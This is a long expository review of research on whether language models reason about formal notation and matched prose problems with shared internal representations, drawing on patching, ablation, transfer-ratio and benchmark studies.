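# Do Language Models Reason About Formal and Natural-Language Problems With the Same Internal Representations?

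## The same problem in symbols and in prose, and what sharing a representation would mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. People give such models reasoning problems in two quite different kinds of writing. One is ordinary prose. The other is a notation with fixed rules, such as an equation, computer code, a listing of the links in a graph, or first-order logic, in which logicians write statements about "all" and "some". Here is a small deduction in prose:

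> All wugs are daxes. Mo is a wug. Is Mo a dax?

And here it is in first-order logic, where ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then":

> ∀x (Wug(x) → Dax(x)). Wug(Mo). Does Dax(Mo) follow?

The answer to both versions is yes, for the same reason. We call the version in logic a *formal problem* and the version in sentences a *prose problem*. Together they are a *matched pair* because they have the same logical structure and the same answer.

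A person who knows the notation sees that the symbolic and prose versions state the same problem, but it is not clear that a language model does anything comparable. The two versions share few symbols and tend to appear in different places in the training text. Training rewards correct predictions in each kind of writing, whether or not the model arrives at both in the same way. Correct answers to both versions don't settle the question either, since two unrelated procedures could both produce "yes". Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, list propositions in formal and natural language among their examples of one concept that reaches a model in several forms, and they show that a model can end up learning each form more or less from scratch.

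The nonsense words are there to make it harder for a model to answer correctly without deduction. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (Fang, Thai and Lei, 2026) gives a deduction of the same form with familiar words: every bird can fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety can fly. A model could get that one right just because its training text connects birds with flying. That text would help it much less with wugs.

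### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then reworks each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of models, sets out:

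x′ = x + attention(x)  
x_next = x′ + feedforward(x′)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every possible next token. If the model has solved the problem about Mo correctly, "yes" gets the highest score.

An *activation* is the vector at one layer for one token. *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) studied five models with 28 to 48 layers and activations of 1,600 to 4,096 numbers each. The *residual stream* is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In the wug problem, the residual stream at the closing question mark must carry something that favours "yes" by the upper layers, even though the token is only a punctuation mark.

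A *subspace* is a small set of directions within the activation. Projecting the whole vector onto it discards everything else. A few directions might record that Mo is a wug, while others record that the text is in English. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, each work in a small subspace of the stream.

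One way to examine these vectors is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property from activations. For example, researchers could train a probe to predict, from the activation at "Mo", whether Mo is a wug. If the probe does well, the information is present, but the model may never use it. Finding out whether the model uses it requires intervening on the model, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reserves causal claims for analyses that do this.

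*Patching* is one such intervention. The researcher saves an activation from the model's run on one text and substitutes it for the corresponding activation in a run on another. Suppose the second text reads "Mo is a fep", so that nothing follows about daxes. If an activation from the wug run changes the answer to "yes", that activation was sufficient to restore the deduction. Patching in the opposite direction, from the fep run into the wug run, shows which activations the deduction needs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes these two conclusions, which can differ when, for instance, the model has a backup route to the answer.

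*Ablation* removes part of an activation instead. A researcher might delete the directions that seem to carry "all wugs are daxes" and check whether the model loses the deduction but still writes grammatical English. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero in ordinary use, so setting them to zero can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the lost information. Substituting an average value does less damage, and patching in a value from another example avoids the problem.

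*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples, say ten thousand deductions like Mo's in first-order logic. If the model then also does better on the prose versions, that improvement is called *transfer*. *Chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, such as "Mo is a wug, and all wugs are daxes, so Mo is a dax." A model may write a logical formula in its chain of thought and continue from there, in which case it has translated the problem in its written text, regardless of what happens in its activations.

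### What "shared" can mean

Researchers who say that a model shares a representation between two forms may mean any of three findings. The activations for the formal and prose versions of the same problem may be *similar* by some measure. They may be *interchangeable*, so that the model still answers the prose version correctly when an activation from the formal version is substituted. Or *learning may transfer*, so that training on one form improves performance on the other.

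Exchange is more informative when the patch comes from a formal problem whose answer differs from the prose problem's, for instance one in which Mo is a fep. If both answers are "yes", an unchanged answer could mean that the patch worked or that it did nothing. If the answers differ and the prose run changes its answer to match the formal problem's, the patch has transferred the content.

The three findings do not always occur together, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) shows why in a simple case. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 in two invented languages with no tokens in common. By one measure, the languages shared nearly everything. The activations for answers varied mainly along about eight directions, and the two languages' sets of directions overlapped at 0.944, where 1 is a perfect match and random subspaces of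 the same size score 0.211. Ablating one language's subspace also lowered accuracy in the other by almost 99 percentage points, which shows that the model used the shared directions to compute its answers.

Yet the activations for the same answer in the two languages were unrelated. Their average cosine similarity was 0.015, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. When Riemenschneider and Frank fine-tuned the model in one language to detect sums equal to zero, it scored 49.4% in the other, about the 50% expected from guessing.

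The explanation is that multiplying every number on the clock by the same nonzero k keeps every correct sum correct, because ka + kb = k(a + b). Addition alone therefore doesn't favor matching 7 in one language with 7 in the other over matching it with 21. Riemenschneider and Frank removed this ambiguity by adding a second task, picking the larger of two numbers, because only the true matching preserves the order of the numbers. Cosine similarity rose to 0.843, and the same transfer test now gave 77.8%.

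This is a toy example, and ordinary text contains many other clues about what corresponds to what, but it shows that two forms can occupy and depend on the same subspace while using incompatible codes within it. A reported "shared subspace" for formal and prose problems is therefore weaker evidence of a shared representation than it sounds, until someone shows that matched problems also correspond within that subspace.

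In full-sized models too, representations can become more alike without becoming more interchangeable. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) recorded activations from five models solving the same school mathematics problems in six human languages. They described the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a small number of active features, and trained a second version to give similar features to the same problem in every language. The second version made the languages look more alike at nearly every layer. However, swapping the values of shared features between languages became more disruptive at all 16 layers tested in Gemma-3-4B, and became less disruptive at only 7 of 17 in Llama-3.2-3B.

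### Four hypotheses about the matched pair

At one extreme, a model might have a single mechanism for deduction, with the notation affecting only how it reads the input and writes the output. At the other, it might have two separate mechanisms that happen to agree. Two other possibilities lie between these. The early and late layers might be specific to each form while the middle layers are common to both, or the model might have two mechanisms and an internal step that translates a prose problem into something its formal mechanism can handle. These hypotheses make different predictions.

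| Hypothesis | Do the activations look alike? | Can they stand in for each other? | Does learning carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common mechanism | Yes, through most layers | Yes, through most layers | Strongly, in both directions |
| Two separate mechanisms | Little more than any two texts would | No | Hardly at all |
| Common middle | In the middle layers only | In the middle layers only | Strongly if training improves the reasoning, weakly if it improves the reading of one form |
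| Internal translation | Little, except where translated prose enters the formal machinery | Only after the translation | From formal to prose, so far as the translation works; little the other way |

Howe and Wingate's experiments show that a model can learn separate mechanisms for the same thing, even though doing so is wasteful. They trained small models on the same kind of English text in several disjoint vocabularies, so that each word had a separate version in each vocabulary. These models needed more data and made worse predictions than models trained with a single vocabulary. Howe and Wingate call this *compartmentalization*: the model handles presentations of one concept with largely separate representations and learns little about one from another. The disadvantage disappeared when they started the models with the same vector for every version of a word, so the architecture allows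 a shared solution that ordinary training failed to find. The experiments don't show how common compartmentalization is, because they remove the cues that real notations share with prose, such as a variable named Wug.

The same experiments lend some plausibility to internal translation. Howe and Wingate mixed in passages that gave the same text in two vocabularies, one after the other. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but for most numbers of vocabularies they still did not combine what they had learned in each. With two vocabularies, a model of about a billion parameters fell further behind as the share of translated text grew. With eight, a model of that size began to combine its knowledge, but only once half of the training data was translations. Evidently a model can have a reliable path from one form to another and still keep the two separate. In *routing*, a model uses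 such a path to bring a prose problem to the machinery for its formal version without merging the representations. *Reasoning Compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, applies both terms to matched formal and prose problems.

The idea of a common middle comes from research on multilingual models. Yuan and Su cite earlier work that found language-specific neurons cluster near the input and output, and they find a similar arrangement when the same inference appears in prose, mathematics and code. Fang and colleagues, however, report that prose and symbolic proofs align more strongly in the higher layers, which is not what we would expect from a common middle.

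The hardest part is likely to be distinguishing a common middle from internal translation. Under both accounts, the model's activations on the prose version come to resemble those on the formal version at some layer. If the middle is common, ablating it should harm performance on both forms about equally. If the model translates prose into a formal representation, ablating the formal machinery should harm both, whereas ablating the prose machinery should harm only prose. Transfer is weaker evidence here, because fine-tuning on formal problems can improve prose scores for reasons unrelated to shared representations, such as teaching the model to finish with a clear yes or no.

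### Three contrasts that studies often mix

Studies meant to compare formal notation with prose often vary something else too, usually the meaning of the words. For example, Yuan and Su illustrate *modus ponens*, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", with rain and wet ground in English but with P and Q in mathematical notation. A model that treats the two versions differently might be responding to the notation or to the meaning of the words.

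Meaning affects performance even when the notation is held fixed. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested models on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, written in prose. Asked for an immediate verdict, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument whose conclusion was true in the real world, but only 61% of the valid arguments with false conclusions such as "Some dogs are cats". With chain of thought, the figures were 99% and 93%. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle with misleading names for its actions and objects. The accuracy of ordinary instruction-tuned models falls to almost zero, while models trained to reason at length gradually refine their representations of the renamed items as they work. To separate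 the effect of notation from that of meaning, a study would need to compare all four combinations of made-up words ("wugs") or familiar words ("dogs") with prose or logical notation.

The contrast between language ability and logical ability is different from the one between symbols and prose, though the word "formal" can confuse the two. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "formal" linguistic competence, which is command of grammar and word forms rather than logical notation, from "functional" competence, which includes reasoning. The distinction is based on evidence from the human brain. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Kean et al. (2026), using brain scans and tests of people with severe aphasia, likewise find distinct neural systems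 for language and for logical reasoning.

Hanna and colleagues looked for the same division in five language models. For each of ten tasks, they isolated a circuit, the small part of the network that can still perform the task when they ablate the rest. The circuits for grammatical tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another. The division appeared when Hanna and colleagues ran one task through another task's circuit, as grammatical circuits did better on other grammatical tasks than on functional ones. Neither measure shows whether a model reasons about both versions of the wug problem in the same way, because both versions require logic. A model could keep grammar entirely separate from reasoning and still use either the same reasoning for both versions or different reasoning for each.

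## Accuracy on matched formal and prose problems

The simplest test is to give a model the formal and prose versions of many problems and count the correct answers for each. Researchers have often found only small differences in recent models, and many of the larger differences have causes other than the question's notation.

### Logic notation against sentences

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, tested ChatGPT on computer-generated family trees. The prompt gave about 35 facts about parents and gender, and rules for working out other relations. The model had to judge whether another statement, such as "Lisa is Bob's aunt", was true. Half of the statements were false, so guessing would score about 50%.

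Templates kept the two forms equivalent. For example, motherOf(Alice, Bob) became "Alice is Bob's mother". To take away the meaning of the relations, Tang and colleagues replaced their names with labels such as r1, which gave "Alice is r1 of Bob" in prose. They also tried misleading names, with "sister" in place of "mother", so that the rules contradicted common sense. ChatGPT's accuracy on one tree, in percent, was as follows:

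| Relation names | Form | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless | Logic | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Meaningless | Prose | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| Familiar | Logic | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Familiar | Prose | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| Misleading | Logic | 52.6 | 54.4 |
| Misleading | Prose | 48.7 | 48.3 |

ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher on logic notation when the names were meaningless and 7.9 points higher on prose when they were familiar. The difference for logic is weak evidence, because a tree supplies about 600 statements, and even if ChatGPT judged all of them, a difference that size between two scores near 50% would arise by chance roughly one time in five. The difference for prose is much less likely to be due to chance.

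That advantage probably has little to do with deduction. When Tang and colleagues removed the rules from the prompt, GPT-4 scored 90.4% on the familiar version, compared with 90.0% with the rules, so it was evidently relying on the ordinary meanings of words such as "aunt". The paper's main comparison also mixes meaning with notation, because Tang and colleagues used the form that worked better in each condition, which was prose for familiar names and logic for meaningless ones. GPT-4's best scores in those two conditions, 91.1% and 71.1%, therefore do not measure the effect of notation.

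Later models seem to depend less on familiar words. *LogicSkills* (2026) compares arguments in English with versions in nonsense words. Averaged across models, accuracy in judging whether a conclusion follows was 83.0% in English and 84.4% in nonsense words. Accuracy in translating sentences into logical formulas was lower, at 70.7% in English and 69.2% in nonsense words. About half of the wrong translations were properly formed formulas with the wrong meaning. So even where the meaning of the words no longer has much effect on deduction, models still often make mistakes when translating sentences into logical form.

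A sentence can have an everyday reading as well as a logical one, and longer reasoning does not guarantee that a model will choose the one a test expects. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tests models on arguments whose logical validity sometimes differs from what people would accept in everyday conversation. Models trained to reason at length did well when the two standards agreed but systematically worse when they differed. Ordinary models built on the same base and prompted for a chain of thought often did better.

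### Equations against stories

School algebra allows a more direct comparison on recent models. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, took 85 story problems from earlier research on human problem solving and rewrote each as an equation and as a description of that equation in words. In one story, George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, and the solver must find how far he rode if the whole trip takes six hours. The equation version is "Solve for x: x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6". In the verbal version, the solver multiplies "some number" by the sum of two fractions. All three versions have the same answer, 360/23, or about 15.7.

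Nath and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B. In one condition the models could give only a final answer, and in the other they had to write a Python program that computed it. Accuracy varied with the form of the problem in both conditions, and models often solved one version of a problem but not another. Nath and colleagues call this sensitivity substantial in their abstract but modest where they plot the average accuracies.

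Nath and colleagues measured the gap between each model's best and worst scores on the three forms. This gap is positive even when the scores differ only by chance. A model with 80% accuracy on every form and independent errors would show an average gap of about 7 points on 85 problems. Their significance tests compared direct answers with programs, not one form with another. The differences they found were small.

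Writing programs did not consistently make the models less sensitive to form, and Llama's gap between forms grew. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors came from breaking output rules, such as adding text when only code was allowed, rather than from bad mathematics. An evaluation that counted only right and wrong answers would have recorded these errors as failures to solve the problem.

Models may now solve standard word problems so accurately that they can do little better on matched equations. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested five models and found that OpenAI's o3 solved every problem in a selection from PISA, the international school assessment. Fifteen-year-olds had solved 41% of these on average. The models still made errors on problems that required considering the real situation, such as when a calculation gives a fraction of a bus. A bare equation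 avoids that difficulty because someone has already decided what to calculate.

Rewriting a problem as a story can even help models solve it. *StoryCoder* (2026) had one model rewrite programming problems as narratives and another solve them. The narratives gave better results than repeated attempts at the original problems, including with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In several cases the narrative alone worked better than the narrative and the original together. The originals were mostly in prose too, so the study doesn't compare formal problems with prose ones. The rewriting model may also have done part of the solving by organising the information. But the results are evidence against the idea that more prose always makes a problem harder.

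### Solving in text, in code or in logic

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, made a much larger comparison, across 66 tasks. They varied the form of the *solution*, however, while leaving the question as it was. A model had to answer in one of four formats:

- **Text:** ordinary written reasoning.
- **Python:** a program that prints the answer.
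- **Z3:** logical assertions for a theorem prover, which looks for values that satisfy them.
- **CSP:** a list of variables, their possible values and the constraints on them, from which a search program finds a solution.

In the last three formats, an outside program runs the model's code, and the model gets three rounds to repair it. With Z3 and CSP, the solver carries out the deduction, so the model mainly has to translate the problem correctly. The comparison therefore measures how well models formalise a problem rather than how well they reason about one that is already formal.

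Jiang and colleagues tested ten models. Average accuracy for four of them appears below, in percent, with the share of programs that ran in brackets:

| Model | Text | Python | Z3 | CSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.3 | 37.0 (79) | 33.0 (70) | 25.0 (52) |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 63.4 | 54.0 (85) | 42.5 (80) | 43.0 (75) |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 64.0 (92) | 54.5 (87) | 53.0 (84) |
| QwQ-32B | 75.0 | 68.6 (85) | 61.9 (79) | 65.1 (82) |

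Text was best for all four. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, averaged 6 to 13 points lower in the formal formats than in text, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as an exception to the general advantage of text.

The gap shrinks with scale in some formats but not others. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, it fell from 15 to 9 points in Python and from 27 to 20 in CSP, but rose from 19 to 21 in Z3. QwQ-32B had smaller gaps than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in all three formats, which suggests that long reasoning helps. It didn't help the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the same way, as that model did worse in CSP than ordinary models of similar size.

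Much of the deficit comes from programs that never run. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), a comparison of several logic languages, treats overall accuracy as the share of programs that run multiplied by the share of those that give the right answer. The two shares can vary independently between languages, so formal languages should not be treated as a single condition. Dividing Jiang and colleagues' accuracies by the shares of programs that ran gives QwQ-32B about 81% in Python, 78% in Z3 and 79% in CSP, all above its 75% in text. These figures somewhat overstate accuracy in the formal formats, because programs for the hardest problems are the most likely to fail to run.

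In object tracking, the accuracy gap between formats depends sharply on difficulty. On a standard task with seven objects that change hands, QwQ-32B scored at least 96% in every format. On a much harder version, it scored 41.5% in text but 0.5% in Python, where 2% of its programs ran. The experiment limited each output to 16,000 tokens, so QwQ-32B, which reasons at length, may sometimes have reached the limit before finishing its code.

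The best format also depended on the task. GPT-4o did better in text on humour and other tasks that depend on fine points of language. It did better in Python on sorting words and matching brackets, and in Z3 on several tasks with strict logical rules.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), GPT-5's formal proofs compiled 98–99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 87–97% when each model formalised and proved a problem together. Their baseline accuracy was 85–87% on FOLIO, a set of prose problems with expert translations into first-order logic. This isn't clear progress over QwQ-32B, whose FOLIO programs already ran at least 99% of the time and whose accuracy was 91–94%, but the two experiments used different formal languages, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 often answered "uncertain" when they had no proof.

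### Training on formal solutions

Jiang and colleagues also examined whether training a model in one solution format improves its performance in the others. They had GPT-4o write solutions to problems from the benchmarks' training sets and kept the solutions that ran and gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,300 to 7,400 solutions in a single format, mixed with 15,000 general examples.

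Training on CSP solutions raised accuracy in CSP by 28.1 points but lowered it by 15.8 in Python and 8.9 in Z3. Training on Python raised accuracy in all the other formats. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the large amount of code in the model's original training text may explain this.

In a finer experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained on one format and one type of reasoning at a time. After training on CSP, Python accuracy changed by anywhere from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 15.8, depending on the type of reasoning. The large losses therefore do not seem to be an inevitable effect of learning CSP.

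Transfer was also uneven between text and Python. On induction, where the model must infer a rule from examples, training on text raised accuracy by 16.2 points in text and 17.1 in Python. Training on Python raised it by 28.1 points in Python but only 7.1 in text. On deduction, training in any of the four formats changed accuracy in text by no more than about 3 points.

CSP accuracy on deduction improved after every kind of training, even training on text solutions, which added 15.1 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the low starting score and some easy tasks, one of which rose from 40% to 92%. Such broad gains are hard to explain as transfer of CSP-specific knowledge, since most of the training sets contained none.

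Finally, training the model on all the formats together raised accuracy from 49.7% to 52.7% in text, from 40.0% to 44.0% in Python, from 27.1% to 34.8% in Z3 and from 20.0% to 37.0% in CSP. In Python, about 53% of the programs that ran were correct both before and after this training, so the gain came entirely from more programs running. In CSP, that figure rose from 38% to 54%, so the model improved at writing correct constraints as well as code that runs. Some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the benchmarks, because the training examples came from the benchmarks' own training problems.

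### Planning a proof and writing it down

When a solver does the deduction, it can hide the model's own deductive ability. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, avoid this by having models write, check and repair proofs themselves. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, tests 24 models on 15 tasks. Most of the proofs are in a simple logical language whose rules fit in a short prompt and whose symbols have no everyday meaning.

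A conventional proof checker rejects a proof at the first irregularity. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built one that tolerates minor slips in form and looks for the first real error in the reasoning. For example, a model that infers Q from "if P then Q" and "P" but leaves out a bracket has still made a valid inference. Inferring P from "if P then Q" and "Q" is invalid, and correcting the notation would not fix it.

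Once they separated slips from errors in this way, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that frontier models were often surprisingly good at planning a proof even when they could not reliably write a valid one. They conclude that these are separate abilities. The measured gap between them depends on which deviations the checker counts as minor. A missing bracket is easy to classify, but a skipped step could be either careless notation or a gap in the model's understanding.

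Scores on ProofGrid differ greatly between models. On a basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. Models also wrote proofs containing inferences that they rejected when asked about them in isolation. Since models can be inconsistent even within formal notation, an inconsistency between a formal and a prose answer may not come from the change of form.

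*FATE* (2025) finds a similar gap in algebra. Models typically worked out a proof in mathematical prose and then translated it into a formal language for a computer to check. Human graders found the prose reasoning correct far more often than the formal proofs passed, even though the comparison allowed one attempt in prose and 64 in formal language. *FATE* identifies formalisation as the main obstacle. Part of the gap may exist because human readers let a proof skip routine steps that a proof checker requires in full.

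### Why a gap is compatible with one mechanism

Suppose a model has a single mechanism for deduction, which solves 90% of the problems the model interprets correctly. If the model correctly interprets 99% of formal problems but only 85% of prose problems, it will score about 89% on the formal versions and 77% on the prose versions, ignoring lucky guesses. This gap would come entirely from interpretation, so unequal scores don't show that a model uses separate mechanisms. Equal scores aren't decisive either, since separate mechanisms can be equally accurate.

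Prose gives a model more chances to make mistakes before it starts the deduction. Prose is usually longer than formal notation, and it can be ambiguous, since "or" may or may not include both options and "if" sometimes means "only if". It also prompts the model to use background knowledge, which helped GPT-4 with family relations but would mislead it about a world in which mothers were called sisters.

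Researchers can control for these differences one at a time. To test the effect of length, they can pad the formal version with irrelevant text until both versions have the same number of tokens. To reduce ambiguity, they can define words such as "or" in the prompt and have people check independently that each prose problem has only one reading. To limit the help from background knowledge, they can use the same nonsense words in both versions.

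Studies need to test the reading step separately. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) checked whether eleven models could match formal rules for a programming language to English descriptions, and vice versa, before asking them to reason with the rules. Most did so almost perfectly, so their later failures were unlikely to come from the notation. A matched-pair study could do the same for whole problems and then compare accuracy only on those that the model had translated correctly. It could also supply the correct formula alongside the prose. If the accuracy gap then disappears, the difficulty was probably in constructing the formula. Later work on word problems separates constructing the formula from doing the arithmetic inside the model.

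The required answer format can also create a gap in accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models appeared to be 3.0 points worse at commonsense questions, but were 1.7 points better when asked the same 300 questions again and told to answer with only a letter. The letter-only format was unsuitable for logic questions, however, because it pushed the original model's accuracy below chance. A comparison of formal and prose problems should therefore use the same answer format for both, and the result should also hold under a second format that the model can handle.

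*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that 14 models averaged 81.7% on "syntax" and 56.2% on "natural language understanding". The first figure measures how often the models' judgements matched the validity of the argument, and the second how often they matched the believability of its conclusion, so the gap isn't evidence that the models are better at formal problems. A model that judged validity perfectly would be marked wrong on the second measure wherever validity and believability disagreed.

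Even a well-matched comparison needs suitable statistics. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark containing 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, with new names and numbers. The original study reported that models consistently did worse on the variants and took this as evidence that they could not really reason. Długosz and colleagues tested 20 of the same models, allowing for differences in difficulty between problems, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Studies of formal and prose problems likewise need to use identical numbers in both versions and analyse each matched pair as a unit.

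Comparing results problem by problem also shows whether a model fails on the same problems in both forms, which average scores hide. If two unrelated mechanisms each fail on a random 10% of problems, both will fail on only about 1%. A single mechanism would tend to fail on the same problems in both forms. Shared failures don't prove a shared mechanism, though, because some problems are hard for any method. Models also change their answers when a problem is merely reworded, so different failures in the two forms don't prove separate mechanisms. A better test would compare how often a model's answer changes between logic and prose with how often it changes between two prose versions or two logic versions of the same problem. If the first rate is no higher, switching between logic and prose adds no inconsistency beyond what rewording causes.

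## Training on one form and testing on the other

A trained model's accuracy on matched pairs of formal and natural-language problems doesn't show how it learned to solve either form. Training a model on one form and testing it on the other can reveal more, because learning should transfer strongly if one mechanism handles both forms and hardly at all if each form has its own.

### A ratio for measuring transfer

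A raw gain on prose is hard to interpret. A gain of three points might mean that little carried over from the formal problems, or that no training of that length would have done much better. Comparing it with the gain from training on prose itself helps to tell these apart. The *transfer ratio* is the gain on prose from formal training, divided by the gain on prose from prose training:

transfer ratio = (prose score after formal training − prose score before training) ÷ (prose score after prose training − prose score before training)

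In an invented example, a model solves 20% of the prose problems before training. Training on prose raises this to 50%, while training on the same problems written as graphs raises it to 23%. The transfer ratio is (23 − 20) ÷ (50 − 20) = 0.10, so training on graphs helped a tenth as much as training on prose. A ratio of 1 would mean that both helped equally, and a negative ratio would mean that training on graphs made the model worse at the prose problems.

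The ratio is unreliable when prose training itself produces little gain. If prose training in the example had reached only 0.24, the same gain of 0.03 from graphs would give a ratio of 0.75. A gain that small could also easily be luck, since 0.03 is about seven problems on a test of 225.

Training may also raise a model's score partly by teaching it the answer format rather than by improving its reasoning. One control is to train a second copy of the model on unrelated formal problems with the same answer format and use that copy's score on the prose problems as the baseline.

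The experiments by Jiang and colleagues described earlier allow a similar calculation for the form of the solution. On induction, the ratio was 0.44 when the model was trained on Python solutions and tested on text ones, and 0.61 the other way around. But the questions stayed the same, so the model only had to change how it wrote its solutions.

### Planning problems as prose, graphs and code

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) changed the form of the question itself in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* Their main task is scheduling. Each problem lists the steps of an everyday activity, such as making a salad, with the time each step takes and the order in which certain steps must happen. The model must find the shortest time in which someone with unlimited help could finish.

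Suppose step A takes 10 minutes and must come before step B, which takes 20. Step C takes 25 minutes and can happen at any time. A and B together take 30 minutes, and C can finish in the meantime, so the shortest total time is 30 minutes. In general, the solver can treat the steps as points in a graph, with an arrow from each step to any step that has to wait for it. The shortest total time is the time taken by the slowest chain of steps, called the critical path.

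Lin and colleagues wrote each problem in three forms:

- **Prose:** the steps, times and ordering rules in English.
- **Graph:** a listing of which point leads to which, another listing of the times, and a request for the length of the longest path.
- **Code:** a Python function that finds the longest path, an input for it with random numbers as the names of the points, and a request for the function's output.

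Each form had 1,364 training problems and 225 test problems. Lin and colleagues trained a model on one form and then tested it on all three. They repeated this for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and for several Llama and OLMo models of up to 8 billion, using four training methods:

- **Plain fine-tuning** showed the model each problem with its final answer and no working.
- **Distillation** showed it worked solutions by a larger model, keeping only those with the right answer.
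- **STaR**, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, had the model write its own solutions and trained it on the correct ones, over ten rounds. If the model couldn't solve a problem, it received the answer as a hint.
- **GRPO**, a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write 16 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise, and training made the rewarded solutions more likely.

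Training on graphs or code generally produced high scores on the trained form but did not reliably raise scores on prose. There were exceptions, such as the smallest Qwen model, which improved significantly on another form after STaR training on graphs but still scored far lower on it than on graphs. GRPO gave the best results on the trained form but also lost much of its advantage when the form changed. Larger models showed the same pattern.

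Transfer was also poor between the two formal versions. After distillation on code, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse on graphs. This makes it doubtful that the models had a general mechanism for formal problems that prose problems did not activate.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, found a similar weakness between programming languages, using prompts instead of training. They explained the rules of two obscure languages to six models and asked for programs that are easy to write in Python. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-4o always wrote correct programs for printing two-letter words in Befunge, whose code runs along paths on a grid, but never for computing factorials or Fibonacci numbers. In a language with only eight commands, OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, wrote correct programs for copying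 text 95% of the time but for sorting five items only 1% of the time. These failures show that a change of notation can make a model fail even when both notations are formal. The models may still have had a general idea of sorting, because these languages are hard to write in.

### What the maths and physics results add

Lin and colleagues also trained the smallest Qwen model with GRPO on maths and physics problems, in prose and in parallel Python versions. Its accuracy was as follows:

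| Trained on | Physics, prose | Physics, code | Maths, prose | Maths, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, prose | 0.475 | 0.490 | 0.275 | 0.315 |
| Physics, code | 0.280 | 0.595 | 0.310 | 0.415 |
| Maths, prose | 0.155 | 0.460 | 0.405 | 0.485 |
| Maths, code | 0.180 | 0.425 | 0.240 | 0.585 |

These results don't include the model's scores before training, so they give only an upper limit on the transfer ratio. The ratio would be highest if the starting score was zero, at about 0.59 in both physics (0.280 ÷ 0.475) and maths (0.240 ÷ 0.405).

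Training on the other subject's code provides a rough baseline. After training on maths code, the model scored 0.180 on physics in prose. Compared with that score, training on physics code added 0.100 and training on physics prose added 0.295, a ratio of about 0.34. In maths, the same calculation gives a negative ratio, because the model did better on maths in prose after training on physics code (0.310) than after training on maths code (0.240). With about 200 test problems per subject, the difference in maths could be due to chance. The difference in physics is somewhat less likely to be, so there may have been partial transfer in that subject.

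### Why the graph-trained model adds everything up

On planning problems in prose, the graph-trained model typically adds up all the times. In the example with steps A, B and C, it would answer 55 instead of 30. In a real case from Lin and colleagues, about going fishing for the first time, buying a pole and buying bait take five minutes each and can happen at once. The correct total is 80 minutes, but the model answered 85.

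The model restated every ordering rule correctly in its chain of thought before adding up the times. It clearly did not overlook the rules, though it could have copied them without understanding them. It failed to use them to decide which times to add.

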